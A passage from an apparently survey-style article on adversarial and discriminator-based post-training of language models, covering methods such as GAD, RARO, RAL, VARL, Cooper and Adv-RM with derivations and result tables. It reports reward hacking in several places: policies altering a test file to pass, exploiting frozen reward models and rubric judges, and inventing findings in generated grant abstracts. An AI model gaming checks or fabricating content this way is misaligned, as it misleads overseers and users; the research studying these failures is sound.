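| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

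GAD beat fine-tuning for every student on every test set. Outside the LMSYS prompts, fine-tuning had little effect on the Qwen models' scores, while GAD raised them by about 1.5 to 2 points. On LMSYS, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with GAD scored about the same as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student did before distillation.

The largest student outscored its teacher, which is odd because GAD aims to make the two indistinguishable. Length may be part of the reason. On LMSYS, GAD's students wrote answers 13 to 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's, while the fine-tuned students stayed close to its length. GPT-4o, the judge, was told to rate the level of detail, which favours longer answers. The team also used GPT-4o's scores to choose each model's checkpoint, subject to a limit on length, so those scores affected which checkpoints were compared.

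The human evaluation is better evidence, because annotators compared answers directly. For three of the students, they compared GAD with the original model and with the fine-tuned one, and GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every case. So GAD probably does improve ordinary chat answers, but the size of the improvement is less clear. GAD also takes more compute than fine-tuning, and *SODA* (2026) raises the question of whether a simpler method could capture most of the benefit.

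In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains from GAD in mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student on competition problems, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. GAD raised the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, from 24.2% to 27.5%. Their own method, in which the teacher writes explicit grading criteria and checks answers against them, reached 65.0%. They may have tuned their own method more carefully than GAD, but a discriminator that scores an answer in a single pass may also be poorly suited to problems where correctness matters most.

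### Deriving the reward from maximum likelihood

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO) for such problems. The method trains a policy to write out its reasoning before it answers, using gold answers that come without any reasoning. The probability that the policy gives the gold answer is $\pi(y|x) = \sum_z \pi(y,z|x)$, where $z$ is a chain of reasoning. Maximising this probability directly is infeasible because the sum runs over every chain the policy could write.

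Cai and colleagues instead look for a reward whose optimal policy would make the gold answers likely. When a policy maximises a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best distribution over answers has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

To see why, substitute this definition into the objective, which becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The log-probability of a gold answer under this optimal policy is then

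$$\log \pi^*(y_{\text{gold}}|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{gold}}|x) + \frac{r(x,y_{\text{gold}})}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Now differentiate with respect to the reward model's parameters. The reference term drops out, and the gradient of $\log Z(x)$ is the average gradient of $r/\beta$ over the optimal policy's answers. Averaged over the data, this gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{gold}}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

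Training should therefore raise the reward of gold answers and lower the reward of the policy's own answers. APO defined its game by the difference between these two rewards, whereas here the difference follows from the aim of making the gold answers likely.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If their rewards are 0.3 and 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy chooses the gold answer with probability 0.65. The gradient then raises the gold answer's reward with strength $(1 - 0.65)/0.1 = 3.5$ and lowers the other answer's reward with the same strength. Both effects shrink to zero as the probability of the gold answer approaches 1.

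In practice RARO never computes $\pi^*$ and samples from the current policy instead. This approximation is good only if the policy has had time to adapt to the latest reward. The derivation also shows that the objective is the likelihood of the gold answers, so human preferences affect training only through the choice of examples.

### A critic that reasons and compares

RARO's reward model is a language model, the *critic*, which writes its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the simplest version, the critic is given one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy", and the reward is the probability that it chooses "expert". The gradient above then reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning in which the critic gets 1 point for each correct label. The policy gets 1 point whenever the critic labels its answer "expert".

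This version has a weakness when the policy gets good. If its answers match the gold ones in quality, the critic can only guess, and the policy's reward becomes random noise. RARO therefore shows the critic a gold answer and a policy answer to the same question, without saying which is which, and lets it choose one or declare a tie:

$$R_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{picks gold}] + \tau_{\text{crit}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}], \qquad R_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{picks policy}] + \tau_{\text{pol}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]$$

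For mathematics, Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for declaring a tie, $\tau_{\text{crit}}$, to 0.55 and the policy's reward for a tie, $\tau_{\text{pol}}$, to 0.6. A critic that is 80% sure which answer is the gold one gets an average reward of 0.8 by choosing it and 0.55 by declaring a tie. Declaring a tie is better only when the critic's confidence is below 55%, so the critic has an incentive to choose an answer whenever it can see a difference. The policy gets most of the available reward for an answer that the critic can't tell from the gold one. For poetry, $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ was 0.5, so declaring a tie never gives the critic a higher average reward than guessing.

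The maximum-likelihood argument covers the critic that sees one answer. Cai and colleagues use experiments to justify having the critic compare two answers and letting it call a tie. They also use the same network as both policy and critic, so a training step takes only 15 to 32% longer than in reinforcement learning with a verifier. However, RARO needs more steps because the critic has to learn from scratch what a verifier would check.

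### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the policy combines four numbers to make 24, and the gold solutions came from GPT-5. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, for which they kept only the final answers. The poetry task used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, each with a prompt that GPT-5 wrote to fit it. GPT-5 also judged whether the policy's poem or the human one was better. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate against human poems for the third.

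| Task and model size | Before | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | not possible |

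On Countdown, RARO nearly matched training with a verifier. On DeepMath, it achieved 55 to 60% of the improvement from training with a verifier at each model size, while fine-tuning made the two larger models slightly worse. The best of the other methods on DeepMath rewarded the policy for reasoning that made the reference answer more likely.

The DeepMath result is less surprising given that the critic sees the correct final answer next to the policy's during training. When the two agree, the critic can declare a tie without solving the problem, and the policy receives a reward of 0.6. When they disagree, the critic has to work out which one is right. The critic has access to the same answer key that a verifier would use, although it has to learn that agreement matters. Countdown differs because many expressions can make 24, so a correct answer need not match the gold one, but checking an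 expression takes only a little arithmetic.

Poetry is the only one of the three tasks without a checkable answer. GPT-5 judged the poems, and RARO's won about 64 of 256 comparisons, while those from fine-tuning won 15. The gap is far too large to be chance, and GPT-5 did not write the gold poems, so it was not favouring poems that resembled its own. But no human compared the poems, and GPT-5's judgments may differ from a reader's.

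RARO also tests whether a critic trained against gold answers can pick the better of two policy answers. APO's reward model, which learned from pairs of gold and policy answers, had to rank policy answers too, but there was no test of how well it did this. Cai and colleagues had RARO's trained 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from about 58% to 68.4%, so such a critic can do this at least on mathematics.

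### Why proponents expect more than copying

Fine-tuning trains a model to continue text that someone else wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In an adversarial game, the policy learns from its own complete answers, so training can correct the errors it makes. Among the 14-billion-parameter students, Ye and colleagues found that the fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but scored lower. This suggests that fine-tuning copied more of the wording, while GAD copied more of the qualities the judge scored highly.

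The case is stronger for reasoning tasks. The discriminator or critic receives only the final answer, so the policy can use any reasoning that works. On Countdown, RARO's policy began to try one combination after another, noting whether each result was too high or too low. In one example, it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on the twentieth attempt. None of the gold answers showed such a search. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. The fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%, so it was better than RARO with only 256 tokens.

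The clearest results come from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026), which describes Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a method developed at Edison Scientific. RAL uses a separate judge, which can be larger than the policy. The judge receives one final answer at a time, without the gold answer for comparison, and does no reasoning of its own. The policy's reward is the probability the judge gives to the answer being a gold one. Bou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on three tasks with checkable answers and used the checkers only for evaluation and comparison runs. In Countdown-Code, the policy writes the arithmetic expression into a small program. In the chemistry task, it works out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure.

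| Task | Fine-tuning | Verifier reward | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) |
| Molecular formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) |

Multiplication most clearly shows how this differs from copying. The gold answers contain only the products, so fine-tuning teaches the model to write a product without intermediate steps, and it almost always fails. RAL's policy learned to work through the steps because the judge accepted only correct or nearly correct products. With the larger judge, it did as well as a policy trained with a verifier. RAL's leads of one or two points on the first two tasks are within the margin of error, and it trained for longer than the comparison runs. Even so, matching a policy trained with a verifier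 is a stronger result than RARO's.

RAL even beat the verifier on molecular formulas. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a verifier scores every wrong answer zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which all the answers are wrong. The discriminator gives higher scores to answers that are nearly right. But plain fine-tuning beat both by a wide margin, probably because this task needs little reasoning. A discriminator's advantage seems largest when a good answer depends on steps that the examples don't show.

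RAL also offers a reply to Sun and van der Schaar's warning. A judge may begin by relying on superficial cues such as length and formatting, but once the policy matches the gold answers on those cues, the judge has to find deeper differences. Larger judges did better, as we would expect if this explanation is right. However, the answers in these tasks are numbers and formulas, which have little style to imitate, so the tasks are an easy test of whether a judge can learn to detect more than style.

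Grant abstracts are a harder case. Bou and colleagues trained the policy to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant from its title alone, using real abstracts as the example answers. Readers who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD then saw a real and a generated abstract side by side. They mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 44% for the same policy before training and 21 to 37% for three leading commercial models. The trained policy also began to motivate its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applicants do, but it made the findings up because it had only a title to work from. The judge rewarded this because real abstracts contain such findings and it could not distinguish real ones from invented ones.

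### One model in both roles

SGALM takes the idea further by using one model as both generator and discriminator, with no separate reward model or teacher. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prompt the model with four real training examples and ask for a new question and answer. They then show it a real or generated example and ask which kind it is. The score is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of "Real" and "Fake". One update trains the model to give real examples high scores and generated ones low scores, and the other trains it to write examples that score highly. Each update holds the opposite role fixed, so the model can't improve its results in one role by getting worse at the other.

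With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, SGALM raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 68.0% to 72.7%, while fine-tuning raised it to 68.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, SGALM raised accuracy from 48.0% to 53.0%, while fine-tuning raised it to 51.4%. On the MBPP programming problems, SGALM raised accuracy from 72.4% to 75.1%, while fine-tuning slightly lowered it. SGALM also outperformed self-rewarding, in which a model grades its own answers without real data to correct it, and SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the real answers to its own.

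Wu, Wang and Yao criticise SPIN for assuming that the model's answers are always worse than the real ones. SGALM's discriminator makes a similar assumption, since it is trained to label every generated example as fake. Unlike SPIN, SGALM then uses the discriminator's scores to rank the generated examples against each other. Much of the gain came without training the discriminator. A version that only rewarded the model for writing examples it already classified as real reached 70.6% on GSM8K and 52.6% on ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, adversarial training added less than half a point, well within the margin of error.

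After one round, the model's average score was still above 0.9 for real examples but had fallen below 0.2 for generated ones. SGALM kept learning because it rescales the scores within each batch, so that only their order and spacing matter. Such an imbalance could still eventually stop the learning. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), also motivated by stability, modifies GAD by keeping older student answers in the discriminator's training data.

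### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the teacher's values

Results on puzzles and poems are weak evidence of whether a model behaves as people intend, and so are those in *GLARE* (2026), which applies a similar discriminator to predicting how meetings will continue. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) studies a task closer to alignment. Its method, PARED, learns from 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote to Helpful and Harmless prompts, some for adults and some for children. The discriminator, a simple statistical classifier, receives only eight measurements of each answer, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. It learns which combinations of these measurements distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's, and PARED refits it as the policy changes.

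With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Adding PARED after fine-tuning raised this to 85.8%. DPO, trained to prefer GPT-5.1's answers to the policy's, reached 82.0%. PARED without prior fine-tuning reached 72.1%, less than fine-tuning alone.

PARED does not show that preference data is unnecessary, because two of its eight measurements come from Gemma, a model that can already judge helpfulness and harm. But those scores can't explain the whole gain. When Wiliński and colleagues rewarded the fine-tuned policy directly for high Gemma scores, its win rate fell to 73.8%. The examples evidently taught the discriminator how much of each quality was appropriate. GAD and RARO have a similar but less visible dependence. Their discriminators start from chat models already trained to be helpful, and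 some of what they reward may come from that training.

Training a model on another model's answers also passes on that model's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers gave teacher models particular value preferences and then distilled the teachers into students using ordinary tasks. The students acquired the preferences even though none of the tasks asked for opinions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the teacher only scores tokens that the student generated. Neither study tested GAD, but its loss would not filter out a teacher's values, because any trace of them in the text helps the discriminator tell the teacher's answers from the student's.

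Good behaviour does not transfer reliably either. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can match its teacher's performance without matching all of its other properties. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models leaked less private information than ordinary instruction-tuned models and were only slightly more toxic. However, their rate of stereotyping on harmless prompts was 10.5%, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. A developer who distils a well-behaved model therefore still has to test the student's behaviour.

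## The case for combining a discriminator with an independent check

RAL's judge rewarded grant abstracts that cited invented findings. A third group of researchers would guard against such failures by pairing the discriminator with a *verifier*, a program or judge outside the adversarial training that checks whether an answer is right. The discriminator then only has to judge the qualities that nobody has managed to write a test for. For example, a bug fix would have to pass its unit tests, and the discriminator would judge whether the programmer could still recognise the code.

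### A reward that needs both signals

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) at MIT introduce Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), which multiplies the two signals:

$$R(x,y) = V(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

$V$ is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer. The *feature map* $\phi$ determines which part or description of the answer the discriminator receives.

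Suppose the policy writes four fixes for one faulty program. The table compares their rewards under the verifier alone, under VARL's product, and under a simple sum of the two signals.

| Fix | $V$ | $D$ | Verifier alone | Product (VARL) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit that works | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Complete rewrite that works | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Small edit that fails | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
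| Complete rewrite that fails | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

VARL trains the policy with GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. With the verifier alone, both working fixes score 0.5 above the group's average, so training reinforces them equally. With the product, the average is 0.225. The small working edit scores 0.575 above that average and the working rewrite scores 0.125 below it, so training makes the rewrite less likely even though it is correct.

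The discriminator's score only matters for answers that pass the check, so VARL trains the discriminator only on those answers. The discriminator then can't rely on human fixes working more often than the policy's, and has to find some other difference between them.

The average reward splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \cdot D] = \alpha \cdot S, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[D \mid V = 1]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pass rate and $S$ is the average human-likeness of the answers that pass. In the example, their product is $0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.225$. Damani and colleagues define the second factor as an average over all the policy's answers, which gives the same result only if passing and failing answers look equally human on average.

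If the discriminator is the best possible one, $S$ measures how closely the policy's passing answers match human ones. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of human answers and $\pi_+$ that of the policy's passing answers, both described by their features $z$. Then $D = \rho/(\rho+\pi_+)$, and averaging it over the passing answers gives

$$S = \frac{2-\Delta}{4}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_z \frac{(\rho(z)-\pi_+(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi_+(z)}$$

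$\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. $S$ therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. A correct answer from a policy that matches people perfectly earns 0.5, because the discriminator can do no better than chance.

The previous section used the logarithm of $D/(1-D)$ as the reward, which fails when multiplied by a verifier's score. A correct answer of a kind that makes up 10% of the examples and 40% of the policy's output would earn −1.39, while a wrong answer would earn 0. The average of the log reward is never above zero, so the policy could do better by answering wrongly. The square root of $D/(1-D)$ is always positive but has no upper limit. At $D = 0.99$ it is already about 10, and a few such answers could dominate an update. The probability $D$ avoids both problems because it stays between 0 and 1, and it gives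 the correct answer in the example a reward of 0.2.

### Choosing what the discriminator compares

For bug fixing, the feature map removes the policy's written reasoning. The human fixes include no written reasoning, so the discriminator could otherwise use it to identify every policy answer.

For stories, the discriminator receives a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instead of the full text. Damani and colleagues chose this partly because a discriminator trained on whole stories relied heavily on their length. But Gemini also has to assess how well structured and how original each story is, so the discriminator learns from Gemini's assessments of quality as well as from the human examples. PARED similarly depended on Gemma's scores.

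The feature map lets a developer decide which human qualities the policy should match. The discriminator can't enforce any quality the map omits, and if the map includes an irrelevant difference, training rewards the policy for copying it.

### Results on bug fixing and stories

The bug-fixing data contain 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests, each with unit tests and a human-written fix. VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on 500 test programs from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the verifier alone. But verifier-only training taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to, while the model trained with VARL made edits about as small as the human ones.

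In one example, a program failed because it stored the result of Python's `.sort()`, which returns nothing, and used `^` instead of `**` for powers. A model fine-tuned on the human fixes corrected the second error but missed the first. The verifier-only model wrote a shorter program that used a different formula and was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both errors and kept the original method. However, edit size is easy to compute, so a developer who cared only about small edits could subtract it from the reward. A discriminator is more useful for qualities that can't be calculated with a formula.

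Story writing is closer to that case. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on 25,000 Reddit writing prompts, each with a well-rated human story. No program can check a story, so the "verifier" was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which passed a story if it judged the story better than the human one. For the final evaluation, GPT-5.5 made the comparison under different instructions. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

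Verifier-only training won slightly more often, although with 200 test prompts the difference may be chance. Its stories were much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones and styles. A single ominous story is not unusual, but a discriminator can still penalize an excess of them. If tone were the only feature and half the policy's stories were ominous, the best discriminator would score each ominous one at only $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or 0.17, so the policy would gain by writing other kinds.

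A KL penalty keeps the policy near a model fine-tuned on human stories, but it made the stories less human-like than VARL did. Damani and colleagues tried two strengths of penalty with verifier-only training. The stronger one kept the stories more human-like but lowered the win rate. Their explanation is that the penalty applies to each token, whereas tone and structure belong to the whole story.

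### Can the discriminator do without the verifier?

Damani and colleagues also trained the policy on the discriminator's score alone. In bug fixing, this kept edits small but did not improve accuracy. They infer that style is easier to learn from examples than correctness, since the size of an edit is visible in the text, while a correct edit looks much like an incorrect one.

RAL seems to contradict this, because a policy trained with its judge learned multiplication and Countdown-Code from reference answers alone. Bou and colleagues also included VARL's product reward as a baseline, using a judge the same size as the policy. On Countdown-Code, RAL with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook this baseline after 4,000 training steps. VARL's discriminator was no larger than its policy, and one pass through the bug-fixing data at 128 prompts per step is only about 170 steps. The bug-fixing result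 may therefore reflect a small discriminator and short training. Contest programs are probably also harder to judge than arithmetic expressions.

A developer who already has unit tests gains little by waiting for a larger discriminator to learn to recognise working programs, even if it could. The disagreement over whether it could matters more for tasks without tests.

### Multiplying, adding or ranking

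When Damani and colleagues replaced the product with a sum, the results on bug fixing hardly changed. On Countdown-Code, where the policy can pass by altering the test file, the product did much better. They argue that the product puts correctness first, but a sum also scores every passing answer above every failing one, because $D$ is below 1 (see the table above). The two differ more importantly on passing answers that the discriminator recognises as the policy's. A sum still gives these a reward of at least 1, while the product gives them almost nothing. The product therefore lets the discriminator correct the verifier when the verifier wrongly passes an answer.

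Neither rule guarantees that the outputs most likely to be correct earn the highest average reward. Suppose small edits pass 60% of the time with $D = 0.8$, and rewrites pass 90% of the time with $D = 0.1$. The product gives small edits an average reward of 0.48 and rewrites 0.09, so training pushes the policy toward small edits even though they fail more often. A programmer may want this, but it wouldn't suit a task where a wrong answer is dangerous.

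Adding a discriminator's score to a verifier's can still work well when the verifier is reliable. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics problems, using an exact-match check on the final answer as the verifier. The discriminator scores short slices of the reasoning. It learns to distinguish the policy's slices from reference slices, and to give higher scores to slices from solutions that end in a correct answer. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% before training, 56.3% after training on exact match alone, 58.6% with a fixed discriminator added, and 61.3% when the discriminator trained alongside the policy. The results on the 2025 AIME followed the same order. The scores are averages over 30 attempts per problem, but the 2.7-point gain from joint training amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The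 discriminator had also learned from another model's judgments of sound reasoning before adversarial training began, so resemblance to the reference solutions was not its only source of information.

Like the verifier alone, the product gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every answer in a group fails. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) ranks the failures too. It rescales a reward model's scores separately for passing and failing answers, so that failures score between $-a$ and $a$ and passes between $1-b$ and $1+b$. With both constants at 0.1, the best failure scores 0.1 and the worst pass 0.9. On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.3 with this method, 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

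Their reward model was frozen, so the result supports their way of combining the signals, not adversarial training. They also found that simply blending raw reward scores with the rule made training unstable. Unlike probabilities, raw scores are unbounded, which may be why addition worked better in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. *VeriGate* (2026) separates the two signals further by using a step-by-step reward model only for groups in which every answer fails.

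### Cooper: using the check to retrain the reward model

A verifier can also supply training data for the reward model instead of being part of the policy's reward. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics with Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the correct one. In a test, 96% of the solutions Math-Verify accepted were correct (345 of 360). But it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions (345 of 549), because many were in a format it could not read. Of the 738 solutions it rejected, 204 were correct.

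Cooper therefore relies mainly on the acceptances. At each step:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them with the correct answer in its input, and GRPO updates the policy on those scores.
2. Math-Verify identifies correct solutions among the 16, and Cooper picks one at random as the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.
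4. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. If there is no valid pair, Cooper skips the problem.

Unlike APO and GAD, Cooper never trains the reward model to score an answer lower just because the policy wrote it. The positive examples are the policy's own correct solutions. The negative labels are less certain, because Math-Verify could reject a rewritten solution only for its format. But the assistant is explicitly instructed to introduce errors, so most of the negatives are probably incorrect solutions.

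The researchers trained two small models on 10,000 problems. They compared Cooper with the rule alone and with the same reward model kept frozen. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Before | Rule alone | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH500 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Math Odyssey | 39.3 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, average of five tests | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

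Both policies collapsed when trained against the frozen reward model. Around step 120 of the Qwen run, rewards jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on MATH500 fell. Under Cooper, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The frozen reward model failed even though it had the correct answer in its input and classified 89.4% of solutions correctly on a standard test. Accuracy on a fixed set of solutions is evidently a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will remain once a policy trains against it.

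The reward model's accuracy on that test stayed at about 89.7% after retraining. The benefit must have come from changes in how it scored the policy's new solutions, but the mechanism is less direct than in APO. Cooper's negatives come from the assistant, so a policy answer that exploits the reward model never becomes a negative. Training lowers that answer's score only if the exploit shares something with the assistant's wrong solutions or lacks something that the correct solutions have. Using the policy's own confirmed failures as negatives would be a useful comparison.

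Each model scores only about half a point higher on average with Cooper than with the rule alone. Hong and colleagues make a strong case against freezing this reward model, but a weak one for using a learned reward where a precise rule is available. Cooper would be more valuable where a rule can confirm only a few of the good answers.

### When no verifier exists

Mathematics and code have verifiers because their answers are easy to check, but many alignment goals are hard to check. No program can establish that an answer is honest or that a refusal was appropriate. This leads to the objection that a method requiring a verifier is least useful for the problems where developers most need help.

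Proponents can reply that the check does not have to be perfect. VARL's story experiment used a language model's preference as its verifier and still produced better stories. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much error such training tolerates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on small programming problems and, with probability $p$, reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. Reversing the results turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which flips the sign of every answer's advantage $A$ (its normalised difference from the group average). The expected advantage is then

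$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

At an error rate of $p = 0.2$, the training signal has the right direction but only 60% of its normal strength. In the experiments, error rates up to 20% lower performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the confidence intervals include losses of up to about three or four points.

Random errors are easier to handle because the policy can't learn to exploit them, but a language model used as a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted their results, the policy scored 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. The result for each judge comes from a single training run.

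Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked such mistakes over the course of training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and measured the share that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. A stronger judge reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it, as the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

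VARL's story experiment sensibly guards against overfitting by using a second judge for evaluation. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that answers a policy had learned to write for one judge could also deceive others. Better evidence that the discriminator limited overfitting is that VARL nearly matched the win rate of verifier-only training without the same drift towards ominous, overwritten stories.

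A discriminator might also help when the judge is accurate but its criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger judge, models comparing answers without the list of criteria preferred the original policy's answers to the trained policy's. Training had made answers more complete but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. Good example answers can be concise and relevant even if the criteria mention neither, so a discriminator could plausibly reward both, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not try one. It would be less likely to restore factual accuracy, because RAL's judge accepted invented findings.

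## The case for alternatives to joint training

In APO, GAD and VARL, the reward model or discriminator changes while the policy trains against it. This takes extra compute, and a developer can't test the reward model in advance because the version that will score the policy's later answers doesn't exist yet. A fourth group of researchers wants the benefits of an opponent without training two models against each other. Some attack the reward model and repair it before policy training begins. Some train the policy for the least favourable reward consistent with the human data. Others build the discriminator from the policy's own probabilities, or pretrain a discriminator on many models and then freeze it.

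### Repairing the reward model first

The attacker that Bukharin and colleagues used to expose flaws in leading reward models can also supply training data. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the attacker by reinforcement learning to write answers on which two reward models disagree. The target, $R_1$, should score the answer highly, and a second reward model, $R_2$, should score it very low:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

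$T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting policy's answers to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that an answer that misses this threshold always gets a lower reward than one that passes it. The team tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, after rescaling both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0, an answer that scores 1 under $R_1$ and −2 under $R_2$ gets a reward of 21. An answer that both models rate highly, at 3 and 2, gets −17, so the attacker is not rewarded for writing good answers.

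Adv-RM keeps only the answers that pass the threshold and on which the disagreement is unusually large, about two standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. It pairs each of these, as the rejected answer, with an above-average answer from the starting policy as the preferred one. The team added about 1,000 such pairs to the human ones, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attacker no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the attacks are not very diverse.

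Adv-RM trains the real policy only after the reward model is finished, and the reward model then stays fixed. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models and human preference data, the policy kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a simulated test with a larger reward model as judge, its best quality was only slightly higher. Adv-RM therefore mostly gives developers more room for error in deciding when to stop training. It took about 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as standard RLHF.

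Two language models and a 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the results of the experiment with human data, and the attacker had already fooled that reward model in the earlier tests. A simpler remedy, adding training pairs made with answers to unrelated prompts, also did well, although training with Adv-RM was more stable.

### Are the rejected answers really worse?

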